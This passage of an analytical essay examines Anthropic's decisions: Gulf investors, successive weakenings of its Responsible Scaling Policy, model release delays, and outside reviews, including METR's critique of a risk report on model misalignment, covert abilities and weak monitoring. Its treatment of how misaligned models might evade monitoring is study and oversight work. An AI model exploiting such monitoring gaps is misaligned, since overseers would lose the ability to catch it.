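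Amodei could not have known any of this in July 2025, when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its later value and a cooling market might have left it short of money. The cash also looks less ample next to the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz says the company has promised to spend on computing. But a staff member who argued in 2025 that Anthropic could stay at the frontier without Gulf money would probably have been right. She would have been contradicting a chief executive who knew the company's finances far better than she did.

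The admission about dictators proved accurate. QIA's first investment is now worth several times what it paid, even after dilution from the shares Anthropic has issued since. MGX also gained substantially from the listing, according to *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

### Whether the limits held

MGX is hard to describe as a purely financial investor. According to Semafor, Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate G42 launched it in 2024, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. It also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI. Sheikh Tahnoon's position gives him reasons to be interested in Anthropic other than its share price. But MGX's shares don't entitle him to see Anthropic's models or research, and under the share structure in Anthropic's prospectus, no outside investor can outvote the founders while they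 agree with one another.

Anthropic has also kept its distance on export policy. In 2025 it defended strict controls on exporting advanced chips, which annoyed Nvidia and Microsoft and presumably displeased a Gulf state that wanted more chips. MGX later invested twice, so its money doesn't seem to have depended on Anthropic giving up that position.

Anthropic's large computing deals have also been in the United States. In August 2026 it agreed to rent capacity on a campus in West Virginia from the British company Nscale for $45 billion over six years (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). The same month, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina 2026) described American data centres that the Australian financial group Macquarie and GIC will fund and Anthropic will rent. Anthropic also rents a great deal of computing from Amazon and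 Google, so these deals don't show where all of it happens. But no giant training site for Claude in the Gulf is publicly known, and one would be hard to keep quiet, especially since Gulf governments like to advertise their AI projects.

The pressure Amodei described hasn't gone away. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank, found that in the autumn of 2026 American technology companies were considering moving some of their computing abroad, with Saudi Arabia and the UAE competing to host it. Anthropic can resist that pressure better than it could in 2025. The soft power that worried Amodei came from the hope of future private rounds, and Anthropic, now a listed company with $131 billion in the bank, depends much less on any one fund.

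Anthropic seems to have kept to its refusal of Saudi money at least until its listing. Semafor's June 2026 survey of Gulf stakes in the leading AI companies listed the Saudi-backed company HUMAIN as an investor in xAI but mentioned no Saudi stake in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) likewise named sovereign funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among Anthropic's backers, but none from Saudi Arabia. Since the listing in November, a Saudi fund has been able to buy Anthropic's shares on the Nasdaq without asking the company.

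### What is known of the staff reaction

Very little is public about how employees reacted. The press reported what Amodei said but not how employees answered him on Slack. No employee is known to have publicly criticised the decision under their own name or resigned over it.

The leak proves that at least one person with access to the message wanted outsiders to read it. That person may have been angry about the decision, or may have thought the memo made Amodei look thoughtful. The leak is almost no evidence of what everyone else thought. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people could read the message and each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of passing it to a reporter. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, so the memo would probably leak even if nearly all the staff supported the decision.

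Leaks can make Amodei back down. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he apologised in March 2026 for another leaked memo. It had offended people outside the company just after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he took back some of his language. He isn't known to have taken back anything after the Gulf leak, and Qatar's money arrived on schedule.

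Later critics, most of them outside Anthropic, have shown some interest in the decision, including those who questioned the company's governance in 2025. Shaya Zarkesh was working at Anthropic when the memo appeared, but his letter describes two safety policies as lost to competition, and neither concerned the Gulf. He may not have counted the choice of investors as a safety policy, but he would probably have mentioned a serious revolt over the memo.

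Staff did not necessarily approve of the decision. Some may have argued hard against it in internal threads that nobody leaked. Others may have disliked it but thought it too small to fight over, since it didn't change how Anthropic trained or released models. Employees also own shares, which became more valuable with more capital.

### Whether staff shaped the terms

There is no sign that staff constrained the leadership on the main decision, whether to take Gulf money at all. No objection is on record from before the memo, and the plan went ahead afterwards without any visible change. Either few employees objected in July, or many did and failed to change the plan.

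Safety-minded staff may have had more influence on the terms than on the decision itself, through the objections Amodei expected. He would have had no need to write so much about the drawbacks if he had expected staff to welcome the plan. The dangers he discussed, investors gaining soft power and standards slipping, are also the ones that risk-aware employees would raise. The apologetic passages were most likely meant for staff rather than the press. He did foresee "comms headaches", but he also wrote that the media and the outside world were "very stupid", which would be an odd thing to put in a message meant for them.

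That shows he thought staff needed persuading. They constrained him only if he would otherwise have sought something different, such as a Gulf data centre or Saudi money as well. Some of his rivals did, including OpenAI, which planned a data centre in Abu Dhabi and had MGX's backing for its Stargate project. Anthropic also took money from MGX but, as far as outsiders know, kept its training elsewhere. That is about as far as one might expect a company with unusually worried employees to go.

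But Amodei's own views explain the same limits without pressure from staff. Before he wrote the memo, he had argued publicly that authoritarian states must not get ahead in AI, and the company had lobbied against Gulf data centres. His habit of writing to staff at length about problems could explain the memo's tone. Anthropic also had a practical reason to stay out, since training its models in Abu Dhabi would have undermined its case to Washington for restricting chip exports. These reasons are strong enough that expected staff objections may have had no effect. The public record doesn't show whether that is so or whether the objections made him more careful about a limit he already wanted.

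Staff might also have affected the timing. Bloomberg noted that Anthropic had ignored Middle Eastern funds until 2025. Its chief executive may have been putting off an argument with his employees for as long as he could, but the delay is equally consistent with Anthropic having enough money from Amazon and Google and no reason to look further.

Internal records could settle some of this. If a Gulf fund asked for a data centre or early access to models and Anthropic refused, messages about the refusal might show who insisted on it and whether anyone mentioned the staff. Neither Anthropic nor the fund has much reason to publish them.

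The memo may matter more for the next such decision, because in it Amodei told employees which concessions he considered dangerous and promised to refuse them if investors asked. If he ever proposes training Claude in the Gulf, employees who object can quote his own standard.

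## How the Responsible Scaling Policy was weakened, and by whom

No written rule prevented Dario Amodei from seeking Gulf money, but the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was supposed to stop Anthropic's leaders from training or releasing models when safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since 2023, and in February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause that had made the policy well known. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led that rewrite, has worried about AI for years and apparently wanted the looser policy.

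### The promise and its escape clause

In September 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the relevant AI Safety Level. Scaling means training larger and more capable models. If tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic needed the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, working before it could release the model. Even an engineer who cared only about shipping the next model therefore had a reason to help the safety team finish its work.

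Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But by then the commitment had a large exception, whose growth is traced in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if any rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then have to press the US government for regulation.

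The promise was close to unconditional for its first year and became conditional on rivals' behaviour sixteen months before the widely reported change.

### Nine versions

The table sets out each version, based mainly on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | What changed | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards lag behind scaling | Starting point |
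| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of three; a wider escape clause; a new threshold for models that "can significantly advance AI development" | Mostly looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for helping "moderately resourced state programs" make weapons; no more promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop "sophisticated insiders" | Looser |
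| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause; stronger safeguards become advice to the industry that "we cannot commit to following" alone; new public reports and goals | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The threshold for automated AI research becomes "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, or AI that can replace all the company's researchers | Mostly clarification |
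| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can "request external review" and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | On new kinds of weapon, a model must "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise", not just help significantly; but harm on the scale of COVID-19 now counts, where it previously had to be far worse | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A narrower threshold for automated research; full reports go to "at least 200" employees instead of all with regular clearance; Anthropic must disclose each redaction | Mostly looser |

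### Rules that changed shortly before they applied

The May 2025 change narrowed the set of thieves from whom Anthropic had to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it without safeguards. Until 14 May, the ASL-3 standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the company no longer had to be able to stop a skilled engineer who stole the weights to sell for her own profit. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under ASL-3.

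Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that ASL-3 was mainly meant to keep large numbers of people from getting weapons advice from an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable, but it was just as good in April or the previous October, so the approaching release probably prompted the change.

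Karnofsky recalled that people inside Anthropic disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even technically skilled staff with authorised access must be unable to take the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the bar was lower, and he believed Anthropic would probably have cleared that bar without one of its main new security measures, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The footnote adopted the reading that the company could meet. Anthropic could have kept the stricter reading and delayed the model, which was the purpose of the policy. No public record shows who proposed the footnote or whether any staff opposed it.

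Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had made a similar change in version 2.1, dropping its commitment to define each level's tests in advance. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had answered a sceptic by pointing to the company's commitment to decide, by the time it reached ASL-3, what would halt further scaling. Version 2.1 did add thresholds beyond ASL-3, but Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards those thresholds would require.

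The third case began on 10 February 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold at which a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it liked. Reaching the threshold would have required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. Opus 4.6 can't have been the main reason, since Karnofsky had been working on the rewrite for a year, and Anthropic had already published a report on the model's potential for sabotage that addressed some of the same risks.

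One innocent explanation for the pattern is that people find the flaws in a rule when they first have to apply it. But that is also when a company gains most from loosening the rule. Anthropic did not always choose the easier option. For example, it built the ASL-3 filters against weapons advice and kept them running despite the cost.

### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself promises to keep at least the ASL-3 protections. Outsiders had understood that it would eventually be obliged to have security strong enough to resist well-resourced state hackers, but the policy now recommends this to the whole industry instead.

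Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay if necessary to match their precautions.

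These conditions leave out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The first condition fails if even one rival is close, and the second fails if even one company is careless. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it did not commit to doing so.

Anthropic relies mainly on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals have target dates, in place of the threat of a pause. One goal was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic set the goal in February with "moderate confidence" and a deadline of 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between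 April and September. The goal was specific and fairly demanding, but Anthropic chose it, ran the comparison and announced the result.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. The reports cover some models that the company uses only internally, which the public would otherwise know little about. Williams and Freund consider this a gain, and no other leading developer did it in a structured way when they wrote.

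### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Joe Carlsmith worked before joining Anthropic. In 2023 he helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He is not a co-founder or director of Anthropic, but few employees have such easy access to the leadership.

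On the day Anthropic released version 3.0, he wrote that he had been pushing for the change since February 2025, had led the drafting and took significant responsibility for it. He also wrote that he was excited about the new policy and wished the change had come much sooner.

He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks that seek help with weapons without something like the old RSP. Researchers gave priority to the necessary filters largely because of it, and busy people in other departments agreed to help because of it. But he thinks this worked because the goal was both ambitious and achievable. The policy's next levels seemed to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, and he saw no way to do that within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years. Staff were left to choose between measures that were unlikely to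 work and ordinary improvements that they hoped would be enough.

He also thought the promise was distorting the company's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down alone, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model hadn't crossed it. He had felt that pressure, though he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

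He also doubted that pausing alone would make the world safer. He argued that there is a wide "grey zone" between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out a serious risk, and nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in this zone would look alarmist, and some rivals would see an opportunity.

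The argument about distorted judgement is the most persuasive, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of rival companies. A critic could reply that it justifies letting outsiders judge the thresholds, but not removing the consequences of crossing them. The argument about pausing is a version of the leaders' theory, which risk-aware recruits have usually accepted before they join. Karnofsky accepts it but thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances. He has a private document describing them, but he doesn't trust anyone to write them into a rule in advance.

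The leaders' defence was close to his. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who had become Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead", and denied that this was a U-turn. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, Dario Amodei defended rewriting the policy as necessary flexibility. The board has to approve any change to the policy, and reportedly approved this one only shortly before its release.

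### What employees had told outsiders

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had his sailors do to him. He had been pressing them about whether Anthropic had broken an earlier understanding that it would not advance AI capabilities. Many disputed that it had, and told him that the RSP, unlike such vague assurances, was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Some said the company aimed to resist state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't.

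This is one man's memory of private conversations, and he is a long-standing critic of the company. But other evidence supports it. In the 2023 exchange where he cited the commitment on ASL-3, Hubinger wrote that the conditions under which Anthropic committed to pausing were "very clear", and was dismissive of the person who doubted it. He now says he was describing the policy's conditions, not promising that Anthropic would never change them. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded more, writing that in 2023 and 2024 many employees, including himself, had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thought this reflected poor judgement, and that the policy had helped recruit people who cared about safety.

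Habryka exempts Karnofsky from his criticism, saying Karnofsky's statements to him had been consistent. Another commenter was less sure, and quoted a Karnofsky article on such policies that promised to delay AI development "if needed". Karnofsky replied that the article also recommended escape clauses, and that he had always expected these policies to work by leading to regulation. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself.

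Habryka considers the old policy unworkable for a company with Anthropic's strategy. He thinks Anthropic should never have published it, and he doesn't think the company should have kept it. But he objects that the company and its staff benefited from the promise, which made their work easier to defend, and he thinks they should face some consequences for breaking it. Some people judged Anthropic less harshly, or went to work there, partly because employees who feared AI vouched for a rule that the company later dropped.

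### Objections from staff, and what changed afterwards

Employees had time to object. Thomas recalled that early discussion of a rewrite along these lines was widely accessible to staff from about January 2025, and that they could read a near-final version for at least three months before its release. Google's staff had no such notice of their company's classified Pentagon deal.

No employee is known to have opposed the new policy publicly under their own name. Thomas came closest, describing "something like mourning or grief" for the 2023 version, but he thought the new one was better and complained mainly that nobody was criticising its details. Karnofsky mentioned a fair amount of internal discussion about whether the Roadmap would push people as hard as the threat of a delay had. He relied on embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to provide the push, and called the question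 open.

Anthropic has not credited any employee with its later amendments to the policy. The most useful one gave the Trust power to demand outside reviews. Karnofsky, the policy's main author, already favoured a change in that direction. He had written that the threshold for compulsory review should ideally be lower, and that he had run out of time to refine it. Williams and Freund had also criticised the conditions for review as too narrow. The amendments did not restore the promise to pause.

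Other amendments reduced the role of staff. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each Risk Report, but from April Anthropic only had to ask for internal feedback. In July it stopped giving the full report to everyone with regular clearance, explaining that some of the contents were too sensitive to share so widely in a fast-growing company. Staff who don't get the full report still get a lightly redacted version. The security concern is genuine, but Anthropic had told the public that employees who read the full reports could object if the published version left out something important, and far fewer employees can now do that.

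### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

The rewriting soon had practical consequences. On 10 November 2026, during its share sale, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus, in which the company based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In a document dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain about this.

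The threshold is high. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In July Anthropic made the threshold even harder to reach. Suppose progress would have slowed from a gain of 9 a year to 3 without AI's help, but AI kept it at 9. Under the definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), that could have counted as doubling, because 9 is more than twice 3. It does not count under version 3.4, which also requires progress to be twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement rather than steady progress.

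Under the old policy, crossing such a threshold would have required the safeguards that Karnofsky considered unachievable. In February he wrote that the leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing one within two years, and it happened in less than nine months. Without the rewrite, Anthropic would probably have had to slow down or invoke its escape clause in the month it went public. It delayed a training run and paused general releases at the end of November, but Amodei (2026) presented such steps as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

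The disclosure is also evidence for Karnofsky's argument about honesty. He predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to admit how capable its models were once the admission no longer forced it to stop, and it then made a striking admission based partly on forecasts. But the admission was in a prospectus, and investors can sue over important omissions, so Anthropic's lawyers might have insisted on it under any version of the policy.

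### Whether outside review works

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, particularly because it dropped the promise to pause, but came to see it more favourably. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an open change to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still objected that the new system relies largely on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. They suggested ways to strengthen it that would take little effort, such as setting minimum staffing for the safety goals or requiring board approval before the release of very capable models. They also feared that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks would loosen theirs without disclosing it. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without a clear threshold, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

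METR then carried out the most informative test so far. A chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's precautions would probably prevent most of the harm from such misalignment if it existed. On 20 October METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

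METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

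This shows that the public can learn things from outside review that it could not have learned from the company's own account. METR's verdict is also credible despite two possible threats to its independence. METR had helped Karnofsky devise these policies, and he had warned that Anthropic's newly rich employees might become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company. Neither seems to have softened the review. But METR's main reason for reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and three weeks later Anthropic announced that AI progress was about to speed up dramatically.

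The policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything after a bad review, and METR's criticism appeared at least seven weeks after the report. Anthropic hadn't yet declared the threshold met, so the review wasn't compulsory, and either the company volunteered for it or the Trust asked for it. Anthropic could still argue that no existing model crosses the threshold, because its November finding was based on future models.

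### Constraint, persuasion or agreement

If Karnofsky changed the leaders' minds, staff constrained this decision in the sense that matters here, because the policy would have been different without him. But the constraint would have worked in the opposite direction from what people who favour hiring safety-minded staff usually expect.

There is some evidence that he had to persuade somebody. He described the change as "very long and effortful", and a proposal that everyone at the top already wanted would probably not have taken a year. But he didn't say who was reluctant. Amodei or the board may have caused the delay, or leaders may have wanted to persuade the staff first. In that last case, leaders' anticipation of how employees would react would have kept the old promise in place for some months longer.

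Karnofsky more likely affected the timing and contents of the change than the basic result. Anthropic had already widened the escape clause before he joined, and it had a strong commercial reason to drop the promise before a model crossed one of the higher thresholds. If nobody had led a rewrite, the leaders would probably have used the escape clause or changed the rule at the last moment. He had more influence on the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the move towards outside review, which a leadership that cared only about speed would have had little reason to add.

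The employees who had believed in the promise are better evidence about the claim than Karnofsky is, because some of their earlier statements are on record. Some who defended the pause in 2023 defended or at least accepted its removal in 2026. They may have had good reasons, since hopes for strong regulation had faded and the thresholds had proved hard to define. But employees can only act as an internal check if they hold to a standard after the company finds it inconvenient, and in this case many seem to have changed their position when the company did.

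Karnofsky's own theory of how the new policy works gives staff a larger role than the old policy did. He wrote that such policies depend mostly on companies having some people who take them seriously, and that the wording can't make a company careful if nobody there wants it to be. A researcher who thinks a safeguard is inadequate can no longer point to a promise to stop, and instead has to convince Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer that stopping is a good idea.

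## When models were released or held back

Anthropic earns money by selling access to its models, so every delay costs it revenue and gives rivals time to catch up. Outsiders know of three occasions before July 2026 when it held back a model for safety reasons: the first Claude in 2022, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and the Mythos models in the spring of 2026. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was a factor only in the 2025 delay, which was by far the shortest. In 2024, the company released a model that some of its early backers thought it had promised not to release.

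### The first Claude

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just trained a chatbot that amazed the team working on it. Perrigo wrote in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 *Time* profile, that Dario Amodei knew a release could bring the company fame and fortune, but worried about the consequences and decided to keep testing the chatbot internally. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after a delay of at least six months.

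Amodei told Perrigo he had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He suspected he had been right, but thought it was "not totally clear-cut". He gave much the same reason on a podcast in February 2026 and, according to NDTV, added that Anthropic lost its lead in the market because of the decision. In March 2023 the company had explained the decision differently, writing that it chose to use the model for safety research first. None of these accounts mentions an employee who asked for the delay.

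Amodei probably didn't need pressure from his staff to hold back a model in 2022. According to the journalist Karen Hao, he had argued at OpenAI that the company should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, and Anthropic did much the same. Many of his employees came from the AI safety community and would probably have disliked a hasty launch, but he held this view before Anthropic existed. A company of 50 people would also have struggled to run a popular product.

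It is easy to overstate how much Amodei sacrificed by holding Claude back. Perrigo thought the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but in the summer of 2022 few people guessed how popular chatbots would become. Amodei gave up an opportunity of unknown value, which is easier than giving up a known sum. Many people in the AI safety community saw the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money, so it probably helped him recruit the kind of employee who might later restrain him. It may not have slowed anyone else down. One critic guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly because somebody there had seen or heard about Claude.

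### The understanding about the frontier

In those years Amodei also led several people to believe that Anthropic would not release a model stronger than those its rivals had released. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors, understood this as a commitment not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The essayist Gwern Branwen discussed the company's plans with Amodei in October 2022 and came away thinking that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to go first. One of Anthropic's critics reports that Nishad Singh, an executive at its early investor FTX, had the same impression.

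All of this rests on private conversations, and nobody has produced a written promise. But Moskovitz and Branwen had no obvious reason to invent matching stories, so Amodei probably said something of the kind, though he may have meant it only as a description of his current plans. Anthropic's early releases fitted the understanding, since Claude 2, released in July 2023, was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, but the same would be true if Anthropic had been unable to match GPT-4. In April 2023, a leaked investor presentation described a plan for a model ten times as capable as the strongest of the day, which would require a billion dollars over 18 months.

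The understanding ended on 4 March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that it set "new industry benchmarks". Perrigo noted that by some measures it was the most capable model available to the public, ahead of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Some defenders argued that Claude 3 hadn't meaningfully advanced anything because it was only a little better than a year-old rival, but when asked, Anthropic said that it thought Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art, and that it had no policy against releasing models well beyond it. The better defence is that an intention isn't a promise, and that a plan made before ChatGPT could reasonably change after its release.

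Employees mostly took that position. Some told a critic that staying behind had been the company's de facto priority for a while but never an explicit policy. When the critic brought up what Moskovitz had understood, people in the group agreed that it was kind of weird, and the conversation moved on. Oliver Habryka recalled others saying that the RSP was the commitment that counted. No employee has publicly described trying to delay Claude 3.

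In his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, Amodei said he had "learned repeatedly" the value of being at the frontier, so he presumably thought differently at first. There is no sign that staff who had joined under the old plan resisted when he changed his mind, though one would expect them to have done so.

Anthropic might have lost little by keeping to the understanding. Ten weeks after Claude 3 came out, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which beat it on most benchmarks, and Anthropic could have waited until then to launch. But nobody at Anthropic could have known how long the wait would be, and the company would have given up its first chance to sell what was arguably the best model in the world.

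### Ten days in February 2025

The delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the best-documented case of Anthropic's employees warning about a model. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in mid-February 2025, days before the planned release, senior members of the safety team told Amodei on Slack that the model might help people create bioweapons. According to a later magazine account, the worry came from a controlled trial, whose results arrived while members of the frontier red team, which looks for dangerous abilities in models, were at a conference in California. They held an emergency meeting in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts, and Amodei joined by video.

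The staff offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours to keep the company on schedule. Amodei refused, saying they would "not do a good job", and gave them longer. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared. Anthropic released it on 24 February, after a delay that lasted ten days in total, according to the later account.

Staff did constrain this decision, because without their message the model would presumably have been released on time. But Amodei chose the length of the delay, which was longer than they had asked for. The people who are meant to restrain the company were willing to go without sleep to keep the release date. That may be ordinary devotion to a deadline, but it suggests that an employee can be very worried about bioweapons and still want to protect the schedule.

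The RSP also supported this. If the tests had confirmed the fear, the company would have had to weaken the model, block some of its answers, or hold it back, perhaps for months, until its unfinished ASL-3 safeguards were ready. It ended up needing only ten days, so the episode is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders respond to a safety warning, but weaker evidence of what they would do if a warning proved correct.

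Amodei called the delay "painful". Rivals were rushing out their own models, and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion. Still, the delay lasted only ten days. Both accounts also rely heavily on interviews with Anthropic's leaders and staff, who would be much more likely to tell reporters about an alarm the company handled well than about one Amodei dismissed.

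### Asking employees whether a model could replace a colleague

Testing whether a model could do an AI researcher's job has become much harder. Anthropic used to rely on automated tests to check that a model was below the old threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's job. Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of those tests. In an experimental set-up, it made one program run 427 times faster. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of an expert's work.

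So Anthropic also surveyed its employees. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report Anthropic published with the model in November 2025, already had a section on an "internal model use survey". For Opus 4.6 the survey became the main evidence. It is the only part of the release process in which employees' judgement is known to be a formal input.

Sixteen people, fewer than 1% of staff at the time, answered the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined".

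METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how the company arrived at that sentence. Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly and then reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it, and the company told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR therefore thought the published sentence was inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

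METR objected to several other things about the survey:

- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 45% chance had to tick the same box.
- The title and opening lines told respondents that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, the next tier of safeguards. One table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
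- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger, who might feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form.
- Sixteen people is a small sample, and METR's earlier trials had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI changes their work.

The missing low option matters most. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the 15 who answered directly thought there was a 30% chance that the model met the threshold. Anthropic could still have truthfully reported that none of them believed it did.

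METR had no reason to think that the messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. It also agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, wrote that Anthropic "went forward anyway based on a survey of Anthropic employees. Yikes." He still thought the release was right and that other companies had worse systems.

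Anthropic's follow-up is defensible in that the threshold was narrow and easy to misread, and a careless answer could have done the company serious harm. But Anthropic could have sent the same clarification to all 16, since some of the other 11 may have misread the question in the opposite direction. The messages also show that the survey wasn't anonymous. An employee who thought Opus 4.6 could do a junior colleague's job had to say so under her own name, then explain herself to people who were trying to release the model. For a short time, the five employees it contacted had more formal leverage over a release than almost anyone else on the staff, because Anthropic could not easily have ruled out the threshold if they had all stood by their answers.

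METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, and one thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. That answer mattered less than it would have in early February, because the rewritten RSP had since replaced the threshold based on entry-level researchers. Anthropic concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that Mythos Preview didn't cross the new threshold.

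### Withholding Mythos

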